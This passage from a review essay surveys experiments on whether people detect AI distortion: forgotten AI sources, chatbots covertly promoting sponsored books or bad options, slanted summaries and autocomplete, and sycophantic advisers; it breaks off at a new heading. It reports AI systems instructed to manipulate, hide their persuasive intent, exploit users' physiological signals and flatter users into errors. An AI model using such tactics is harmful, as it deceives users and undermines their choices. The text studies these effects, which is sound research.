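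Participants had some sense of the problem, since they were less confident about the source when AI had been involved. But they still overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The chatbot made ordinary suggestions and did not distort anything, so the experiment measured source memory, not the ability to detect errors. The results are still relevant because a person who mistakes an AI's false claim for her own idea is unlikely to check the AI.

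People seem to forget the source even when they only read the material. In *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026), 101 German speakers imagined preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and three, such as Wikipedia, had content written by people. In an unannounced memory test, the participants saw the 84 statements along with 42 new ones and had to identify which were old and which website each old one had come from.

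The researchers looked at wrong answers to see whether people remembered the type of website even when they forgot which one it was. Someone who forgets that a fact about volleyball came from ChatGPT, but remembers that an AI supplied it, should pick another AI site, such as Gemini, more often than Wikipedia. But she could also pick Gemini by luck, so Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model that separately estimates how often people recognise a statement, remember its website, remember only whether the website was AI-written, and guess.

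People recognised 79% of the statements but almost never remembered the website (1% for AI sites and 5% for the others). When they had forgotten the website, the estimated probability of remembering whether AI or people had written it was zero for AI sites and 12% for human-written ones. These estimates imply that people who recognised a statement but had forgotten its website would choose the right kind of site 51% of the time if the statement came from an AI and 55% if it came from a person, barely better than chance. The estimate of zero has a standard error of six points, so people may still have a weak memory of AI sources.

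Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have ignored the sources altogether, since they remembered hardly any of the websites. People have little reason to care where a fact comes from when it is trivia for an imaginary quiz, and they might pay more attention to the source of medical advice. But many everyday uses of AI are closer to the quiz, because a person looks something up, gets an answer and moves on.

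This affects how much a company can achieve by announcing that its assistant has been giving wrong answers. In the studies that Blank and Launay combined, warnings given just before the test removed most of the misinformation's effect, but each warning was about one account of one event. A user who has absorbed hundreds of facts over several months, some from the assistant and some from elsewhere, would first have to remember which ones came from the assistant.

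## Experiments in which AI steered choices and opinions

An AI can steer people without saying anything false, for example by praising one option and saying little about the others. Researchers have studied this in shopping, politics and personal decisions. These often have no single correct answer to compare the output with, whereas anyone with the original clip could point out a wrong road sign in an AI summary of it.

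### A bookshop with secretly sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. One in five of the books each person saw was "sponsored". The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no better on average than the rest, and a reader unaffected by promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

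The researchers built five versions of the shop and tested each on about 400 people. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading AI models of early 2026 and showed sponsored books first. In one of these four, the chatbot described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three had no disclosure, another warned participants and labeled those books "Sponsored", and the third gave the chatbot a further instruction to hide its intent.

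Afterwards, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The overall detection score is the average across all participants.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy among those who reported it | Overall detection score |
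|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference on its own. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled, and all five models were about equally effective.

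### Most people failed at the first step

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but those who did named the promoted books with 80.1% accuracy. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall score of 17.9%. With perfect accuracy, the score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had noticed the bias and named books with the same accuracy, it would have been 80.1%, though that is probably too optimistic, since the people who noticed may have had conversations where the bias was most blatant. The accuracy figure is also generous, because someone who names one sponsored book and misses two others scores 100%. Even so, noticing the bias was clearly harder than identifying the promoted books.

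Calculating d′ also requires a false-alarm rate. The nearest equivalent is the 10.7% of people who reported bias in the neutral chatbot, which gives a d′ of z(22.3%) − z(10.7%), or about 0.5. This is roughly the same as for edited photographs in Nightingale's study.

But the neutral chatbot also steered people by listing the sponsored books first, so a person who reported promotional steering was correct. Some people seem to have noticed the order, because those who reported bias named the right books 37.6% of the time, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. If the people who noticed always named the right books and the others guessed, about 22% of the reports were genuine. The false-alarm rate would then be about 8% and d′ about 0.6. Only 43 people reported bias in this version, so the correction is rough. Measuring the true false-alarm rate would require a chatbot with no sponsored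 books.

The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with the neutral one, and about 22 in 100 people reported bias. Even if the chatbot had influenced all of those who reported bias, at least another 12 in 100 changed their choice without reporting any. The real number is probably higher, because some of the people who noticed the bias presumably resisted it.

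### Hiding the persuasion also weakened it

Salvi and his co-authors used other AI models to label the chatbot's tactics. The persuasive chatbot used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and it described sponsored books in 67 more words on average. Plainly false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly and minimally. This is a correlation and may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics in response to each customer.

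A customer who checked each sentence for errors would therefore have found very few. The distortion was in how the chatbot's descriptions differed from book to book. Unlike a reader of a filtered stream of reports, she had the evidence on her screen, but she would have had to think of comparing the descriptions.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it reduced this contrast. The difference in length fell to 29 words, and the chatbot described the other books more fully. Fewer people reported bias (14.6%, compared with 22.3%), but fewer also chose a sponsored book (40.7%, compared with 61.2%). Differences in tactics and wording together accounted for over 90% of this drop in persuasion, so the chatbot's most effective techniques seem to have been among those that revealed its bias.

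It is doubtful that concealment made persuasion of a given strength harder to notice. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the openly enthusiastic one raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points and the share of people who noticed by 12, while the concealed one raised them by 14 and 4. Both therefore produced roughly three extra sponsored choices for every extra person who noticed, though the concealed chatbot's ratio is very uncertain because its 4-point difference is small enough to be due to chance. The concealed version could still be useful to a seller, since it raised the share of sponsored choices by half and people noticed only slightly more often than with the neutral chatbot.

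### When people knew about the promotion

The warning and labels told people that the chatbot would promote some books and identified those books. This is a form of *intent disclosure*, which means telling users what a system is trying to get them to believe or do, and not merely that it is an AI. Even so, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 15-point reduction to a small increase, which rules out a large protective effect but not a modest one. The researchers also did not assign people to the two versions at random, because they tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February.

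Oddly, six in ten people who were warned and saw the labels reported no bias or promotional steering. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought the question was only about hidden bias, and so not counted the labelled promotion. In that case, the 39.9% understates how many knew about the promotion.

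A later part of the experiment supports the researchers' explanation. Participants chose whether to keep their book or exchange it for $1, then chose again after learning the study's purpose and which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions but hardly changed in the search version. One of the persuasive versions had labeled the sponsored books from the start, so its participants apparently still learned something from being told that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

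Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book, with no reliable difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that people wanted the books the chatbot had promoted. But about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost at least $2.99, so most of them can't have cared much which book they chose. As with choice blindness, people might notice more when the stakes are higher.

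### Summaries that lean one way

An AI can influence a purchase even when nobody is using it to sell something. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews affect shoppers. The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers used both real summaries and versions with the judgments reversed, so that a camera's fast autofocus became slow.

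Summaries and reviews both changed people's opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Reading order mattered most, and the source people read first set their opinion. Reviews read second could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but a summary read second did little to change one formed from reviews.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people often underestimate how much they rely on AI summaries. This may be right, but a shopper could know that a harsh summary had put her off the camera and still find the reviews more helpful. Researchers could test the conclusion more directly by asking people to estimate how much each source had changed their ratings and comparing the estimates with the actual changes.

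Search engines usually put their AI summaries first, an influential position. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary. People who saw a summary held attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its position than people who saw none did, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Summaries that emphasised harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by slightly more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Summaries that emphasised benefits had no reliable effect on either.

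Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly increased its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Most of the influence therefore came from including a slanted summary at all.

In several of Xu's comparisons, people who trusted AI more were also more influenced, but in the memory experiments with the two road signs and the edited photographs, general attitudes to AI made no clear difference. A possible reason is that a false detail can affect memory without anyone deciding to believe it. Someone reading about an unfamiliar health question has to decide whether to accept the summary, and trust in the source plausibly affects that decision. Familiarity with the topic also seems to have reduced the influence somewhat, but only for summaries about benefits.

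A summary can also distort readers' impression of what other people think. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led readers to mistake polarised threads for balanced ones. A summary such as "Some commenters support the ban, while others have concerns" could cause this mistake, because it would be true of both a calm discussion among moderates and a thread with two hostile camps and nobody in between. Showing readers what percentage of commenters agreed gave them more information about the thread, but it also made them conform more to the majority view.

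### Writing with a biased assistant

An assistant that suggests the next words of a sentence can influence people while they state their own opinions, whereas a reader can at least recognise a summary as somebody else's account. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those who used the assistant wrote texts that leaned towards its side, and so did their answers to an opinion survey afterwards.

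A later study of more than 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances*, found the same effect on other issues, such as the death penalty and fracking, according to Dolan's (2026) PsyPost report, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware of the influence. Telling them about the bias before they wrote did not prevent the shift, and telling them afterwards did not undo it.

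People who were unaware of the influence may still have noticed the slant. A participant could see that every suggestion favoured fracking and still believe she had made up her own mind. Knowing how many people noticed the slant would show whether the warning failed because people didn't notice it or because noticing it didn't help.

Late warnings worked much better in the memory experiments that Blank and Launay combined. People who learn that an account of a crime was unreliable may still remember the crime itself. Someone who has just written an essay in favour of fracking may have no clear earlier opinion to return to, especially if she had hardly thought about the subject. She may also regard the arguments as her own, as Zindulka's participants did with many of the chatbot's ideas.

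### Advisers with hidden objectives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that steered people towards options the researchers had designed to be worse, whereas the promoted books in the bookshop were as good as the others. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary problems. One group considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the other considered emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Every problem had one good solution and three bad ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again.

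One adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden objective to promote a particular bad option, and a third had the same kind of objective and a list of psychological tactics. People who talked to either manipulative adviser shifted towards a bad option in about 60% of the financial decisions, compared with 28% (36% in the paper's abstract) for those who talked to the helpful one. For the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% and 13%. The study's final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the final version reports that the manipulative advisers multiplied the odds of preferring the bad option by five to eight.

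Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the adviser had ulterior motives, but some raised the possibility in their feedback:

| | Helpful adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected influence, financial problems | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Suspected influence, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Called the adviser helpful, financial problems | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
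| Called the adviser helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

These unprompted comments probably undercount suspicion, because people who had doubts might not have thought to mention them. The groups were also small. The 13.2% and 28.9% correspond to about five and 11 people out of 38, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the psychological tactics raised more suspicion without making the adviser more effective.

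Sabour and colleagues treat the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This inference is not quite safe, because someone can suspect influence and still find the advice useful. In their study, 28.9% of people who used the tactical adviser on financial problems suspected influence, and 78.9% called it helpful. These add up to more than 100%, so about three people or more must have done both.

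Users' ratings are nevertheless a poor way to identify chatbots that distort. In four experiments from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially change people's beliefs in both directions. Participants whose AI argued for the theory rated it as more informative and more collaborative than participants whose AI argued against it did, and they came away with more trust in AI.

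Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. This is more encouraging than the result for writing assistants, perhaps because a correction can refute the specific claims behind a conspiracy theory, whereas people told only that an assistant was biased must work out which of their own arguments to drop. Costello and colleagues also found that the AI was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to use only accurate information, so this restriction protected people who might not have noticed any distortion.

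Users have even less to notice when an AI influences them using information they don't know it has. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the researchers passed the wearer's heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot and told it to adapt its arguments. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of these conversations and 26% of the others. Before the third of the four conversations, the researchers revealed that the chatbot could read these signals. People then rated it as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved any less. Because the disclosure always came at the same point, tiredness or practice could also have lowered the ratings.

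People who knew what to look for could easily see the adaptation. In a preliminary test, four researchers judged whether the chatbot had adapted its responses to emotion. They said yes in 251 of 252 judgments when it had the signals and an instruction to use them, and in 18 of 252 when it had neither. That is a d′ of about 4, compared with about 0.5 for customers of the persuasive bookshop. The tasks differ greatly, but the contrast suggests that people can miss a distortion in ordinary use even when it is obvious to a trained evaluator. A timely warning may narrow this gap. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) mentions research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a warning.

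Trying to work out a chatbot's purpose will not always help, because there may be no hidden agenda to find. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with about 600 people, found that talking to an AI changed opinions even when the researchers had not told it to persuade.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, whereas all of the experiments above put people into a conversation or task built around the topic. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive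 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect is hard to tell from no effect, because if the groups were equal in size, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small between two of them.

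These figures measure influence, not how many people noticed the covert arguments. Participants may have missed the arguments entirely, or noticed them and pushed back, and either would fit an average change close to zero. The study therefore shows that covert influence can be very weak, but not that people detect it well.

The open conversation also suggests that noticing an attempt to persuade gives people little protection. Its persuasive purpose was obvious, yet it had about ten times the effect. The labelled version of the bookshop suggests the same. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may still find its arguments convincing, and changing their minds is reasonable if those arguments are sound. Knowing about the attempt helps only if it leads people to check the claims or look for the other side.

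One likely reason the covert chatbot had so little effect is that people seldom discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot. The average effect includes everyone in the group, whether or not the subject came up, so it can't show whether few people heard the covert arguments or the arguments were weak. If only one person in ten had raised the subject, an average of 0.034 standard deviations would mean a change of 0.34 among those who did, almost as much as the open conversation produced. If nearly everyone had raised it, the arguments themselves must have been weak, perhaps because the chatbot had to fit them into conversations about something else.

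Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to debate politics. This is a good reason for caution about results such as Costello's, in which the researchers chose the subject and everyone had to discuss it. It applies less when people ask a chatbot what to buy or how to handle a quarrel, or read an AI summary above their search results, because they have raised the subject themselves and want an answer. In these cases the AI can influence every user who asks, and the bookshop experiment is probably a better guide than the eight-week study, at least for cheap purchases that people do not think about for long.

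## Experiments on recognising a sycophantic AI

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually reveal whose side they are on, and a sycophantic chatbot takes that side. In most experiments, users trust and like such a chatbot, even though they know their own opinion and can see the reply repeating it. The main exception is a set of studies in which people read someone else's conversation and readily noticed the flattery.

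### Why agreement escapes notice

Discrepancy detection requires a conflict between new information and what a person remembers or believes. Suppose a manager thinks the March launch is safe and asks the assistant to confirm it. A reply that March looks like a solid plan wouldn't conflict with anything she believes. She is more likely to question an honest reply about the unfinished tests, because it would contradict her belief. When the AI flatters people, they therefore lack the cue that helps them catch other errors, even though they would have it if the AI corrected them.

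A user might notice that the assistant always agrees with her, but the more she overrates her own judgment, the less suspicious this will seem. Suppose the assistant endorses ten of her ideas in a row. If she thinks half of her ideas are good, she should expect an honest adviser to endorse all ten only about once in 1,000 times (1/2¹⁰), so she should suspect flattery. If she thinks nine in ten are good, she should expect it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so ten endorsements won't seem unusual.

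In personal matters there is often no fact to check, and flattery doesn't always look like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. If a chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her while telling her what she wanted to hear.

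### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and her co-authors first measured how often AI models side with the user. In the version of their paper published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they report that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

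The published paper describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

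The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts and found larger effects. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Participants who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups about equally.

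Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

There is much less evidence on whether participants recognised the sycophancy. After the conversation or reply, they wrote a few sentences about their impressions, and an AI model labelled the texts that called the adviser objective, fair or unbiased. Cheng and colleagues found such remarks in 7% of the texts about the sycophantic AI and 8% of those about the other AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants praised the sycophantic AI for its "honest assessment".

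The similar percentages show that people volunteered praise for the AI's objectivity about equally often in both conditions. They do not measure how many people noticed that the sycophantic AI was one-sided. Nobody asked the participants whether the AI was objective, and more than nine in ten did not mention the subject, so many could have found it one-sided without writing it down. In the live experiment, the other chatbot was not objective either, because it disapproved of whatever the person had done.

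In one of the later experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate the adviser's objectivity, and found that sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on those who saw it as more objective. Seeing an adviser as objective may make people more willing to believe it. But participants gave this rating after reading the reply, so some may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them.

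Comparing approval with disapproval also leaves it unclear whether people liked the flattery or disliked the criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral chatbot. In the study, 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

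People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people therefore seem to recognise a difference in objectivity, and others may recognise it but care more about feeling understood. The neutral chatbot may also have seemed unusually cold, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies.

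### Which chatbot seems biased

Political conversations provide a more direct test, because researchers can ask participants whether the chatbot was biased. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

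Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The disagreeable chatbots were indeed biased, because they had instructions to push in one direction, but participants missed the same kind of slant when it favoured their own side. A user who chose a chatbot on this impression would reject the one that challenged her and keep the one that flattered her. Partisans judge news similarly when they see neutral coverage from an opposing outlet as hostile.

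The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. To find out why, the third experiment had some chatbots give facts that supported or opposed the participant's view, and others validate or disagree without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, and validation accounted for the effect on enjoyment.

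This makes sycophancy harder to resist. Compliments are its most recognisable sign, but a user who learned to ignore them would still absorb a one-sided selection of facts. A chatbot could also stop giving compliments but still select facts this way, which would make its sycophancy harder to notice without removing most of its influence.

Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. If this effect lasted, users would find constant agreement even less surprising, as in the example of the ten ideas. But it may not last, because Ibrahim and colleagues found in a three-week experiment that people who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than people who used a neutral one.

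### When the user is mistaken

None of these experiments can show whether people recognise when an AI agrees with a factual error, because opinions about gun control or an old quarrel have no correct answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with known errors. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two programs that train prediction models. Each program contained four planted errors, and each student used a different chatbot for each program.

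Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another AI step checked the student's message for misconceptions. If it found one, one chatbot validated it and the other corrected it. The researchers designed the chatbots to behave alike whenever the student was right, so the sycophancy appeared only when the student was wrong and therefore least able to recognise it.

One of the planted errors was a dataset with about ten times as many people in one income group as in the other. A program that always predicts the larger group would be right about 91% of the time (10/11) but would never find anyone in the smaller one. If a student sees this score and tells the chatbot that the program works well, and the chatbot agrees, the student knows nothing that would reveal the mistake. An experienced programmer would notice it at once, because she would expect a high score on such uneven data and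 know that it means little.

Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the sycophantic chatbot and did significantly worse at the task. They relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree, but far more of the advice they relied on from the sycophantic one was unhelpful. The researchers summarise this as unhelpful over-reliance in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

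Even so, they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, 71% said they had noticed no difference, even though they had used both. An ordinary user has only one chatbot and nothing to compare it with.

With 24 students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. The other 29% may not have detected the sycophancy either. Two conversations about different programs will always differ in some way, and some people would probably report a difference between two identical chatbots. A third condition, in which students used the same chatbot twice, would have measured this false-alarm rate. The result is still the clearest evidence that people can miss sycophancy while it is harming their work, because the researchers measured both detection and harm in the same people.

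### The gap between accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether users rate a more accurate chatbot higher. If they did, a company could rely on their ratings to discourage sycophancy. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the "objective" one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, gave the baseline no special instructions, and told two sycophantic versions to be mildly or strongly agreeable.

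They first tested the personas without users. All four answered neutral questions about equally well. The researchers then asked questions that invite common misconceptions and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong or alternative answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales:

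| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The persona that was most accurate under pressure received the lowest ratings, and people trusted it less than the baseline. People gave similar ratings to the baseline and the strongly sycophantic persona, even though their accuracy differed by 51 percentage points.

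We can't conclude from this that people preferred wrong answers or failed to notice them. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, while the participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so they may have seen few outright errors. The instructions also changed the personas' tone, not just their readiness to agree, so people may have objected to how the objective persona disagreed. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limits. Researchers could separate the effects of tone and agreement by comparing a warm chatbot that disagrees with a cold one that agrees.

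The practical harm was also small. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between personas. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas, and the quality of the final emails did not differ reliably between personas. The tasks may have been too easy for worse feedback to matter. Writing a complaint about noisy neighbours requires little expertise, whereas the students repairing programs depended much more on the chatbot.

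*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which found effects that most experts did not expect. About 1,500 people were given a selection of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest savings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes, and for others they decided alone.

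The ordinary version of the chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Its behaviour was typical of leading models. Yet people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that AI would push such people further apart. The chatbot also slightly improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer.

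This is probably because the remaining 38% of its arguments were useful. People who lean one way have probably already thought of the main reasons for their view, and may learn more from one argument against it than from two in favour. In the Bayesian models of sycophancy, by contrast, users treat every supporting reply as new evidence.

This is good evidence that ordinary sycophancy does not always make people more extreme, but it does not show that sycophancy is harmless. Another version of the chatbot, instructed to make people feel confident in their initial leaning, produced no significant change compared with deciding alone. Extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the moderating effect. A fully balanced chatbot, which Conlon and Schwardmann did not test, might have had a stronger moderating effect than the ordinary version.

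Participants also rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, although they did not know how the versions differed. This is the best sign in these experiments that users react against excessive sycophancy without anyone pointing it out. They may have recognised the flattery, or only sensed that they were learning less. Either way, the result fits a pattern in which people dislike contradiction but gain little from more flattery than chatbots already provide.

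### Readers who could tell

The strongest evidence that people can recognise sycophancy comes from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026). Each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot about a moral or personal matter. The chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Participants scored the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, such as whether it had disagreed with the user's points or "showed excessive flattery".

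In a study with 291 readers, readers gave the sycophantic chatbots an average score of 4.09 and the others 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations (d). If the scores follow bell curves, someone who saw only one reader's score could correctly guess the type of chatbot about 88% of the time. A second study, with 295 readers and new conversations, found a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to guessing correctly 78% of the time. In both studies, readers distinguished the chatbots far better than customers detected the persuasive chatbot in the bookshop, where d′ was about 0.5.

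Part of this difference comes from the extreme instructions. When Rehani and colleagues had three AI models score 838 such conversations, the two types differed by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations, so their scores hardly overlapped. The students repairing programs had a much harder task, because their two chatbots differed only when they made a mistake.

But extreme instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Rathje's political chatbots also had opposite instructions, and users still saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased. Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants score a sample of their conversations for agreement, flattery and one-sided arguments. The assistants' scores correlated strongly with an AI model's, even among conversations with the same version of the chatbot. Outside readers can apparently recognise fairly ordinary sycophancy if they know what to look for. None of these experiments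 varied the strength of the flattery and asked users at each level whether they had noticed it.

The questions probably matter more. A reader can judge whether the chatbot disagreed just by looking for disagreement, but a user judging whether it was biased needs some idea of what an unbiased chatbot would have told her. If she thinks her view is correct, she can notice that the chatbot agreed with everything and still call it unbiased without contradicting herself.

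The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this explanation. At the end, participants rated how much their own chatbot had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched how the researchers had set up the chatbots. Users can therefore recognise agreement in their own conversations when asked about it directly. But the ratings were a check on the set-up, and nobody has tested the effect of question wording by randomly assigning users to specific and general questions about the same conversations.

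Rehani's readers also had no personal stake in the conversations. People may find it easier to see that a chatbot is flattering a stranger than that it is flattering them, since they have no wish for the stranger to be right. This is plausible, but none of these studies asked users and outside readers the same questions about the same conversations, which testing it would require. The ratings in Ibrahim's experiment suggest only that people can notice agreement even when they are the user.

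The scale also measures something easier than detecting distortion. Three of its eight statements concern whether the chatbot supported or questioned the user, and a chatbot that correctly agrees with a sensible person would score as highly on them as one that endorses a mistake. Readers saw more flattery and eagerness to please in the sycophantic chatbots, so they were not responding to agreement alone, but they did not have to judge whether the user deserved the agreement.

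Readers also trusted a chatbot less when they saw it as flattering and eager to please, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies. Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). People don't seem to trust a chatbot less for failing to question the user, although this is more likely than fawning to leave a false belief in place.

A fairer test would include conversations in which the user was right. If people called a chatbot sycophantic as often when it agreed with a sound idea as when it agreed with a mistake, their d′ for unwarranted agreement would be zero, even if they were good at recognising agreement. Bo's experiment comes closest to such a test, because the students' misconceptions could be checked against known answers, and most people in it did not notice the sycophancy.

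## Evidence from AI systems in public use

In Bo's study and most of the other experiments, researchers deliberately built the distortion into the AI. Everyday AI products may distort less, or in other ways. Several organisations have checked the output of these products and reported error rates from 2.5% to 90%. The rates differ mostly because the organisations gave the AI different tasks and counted different things as errors.

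### How often deployed systems distort

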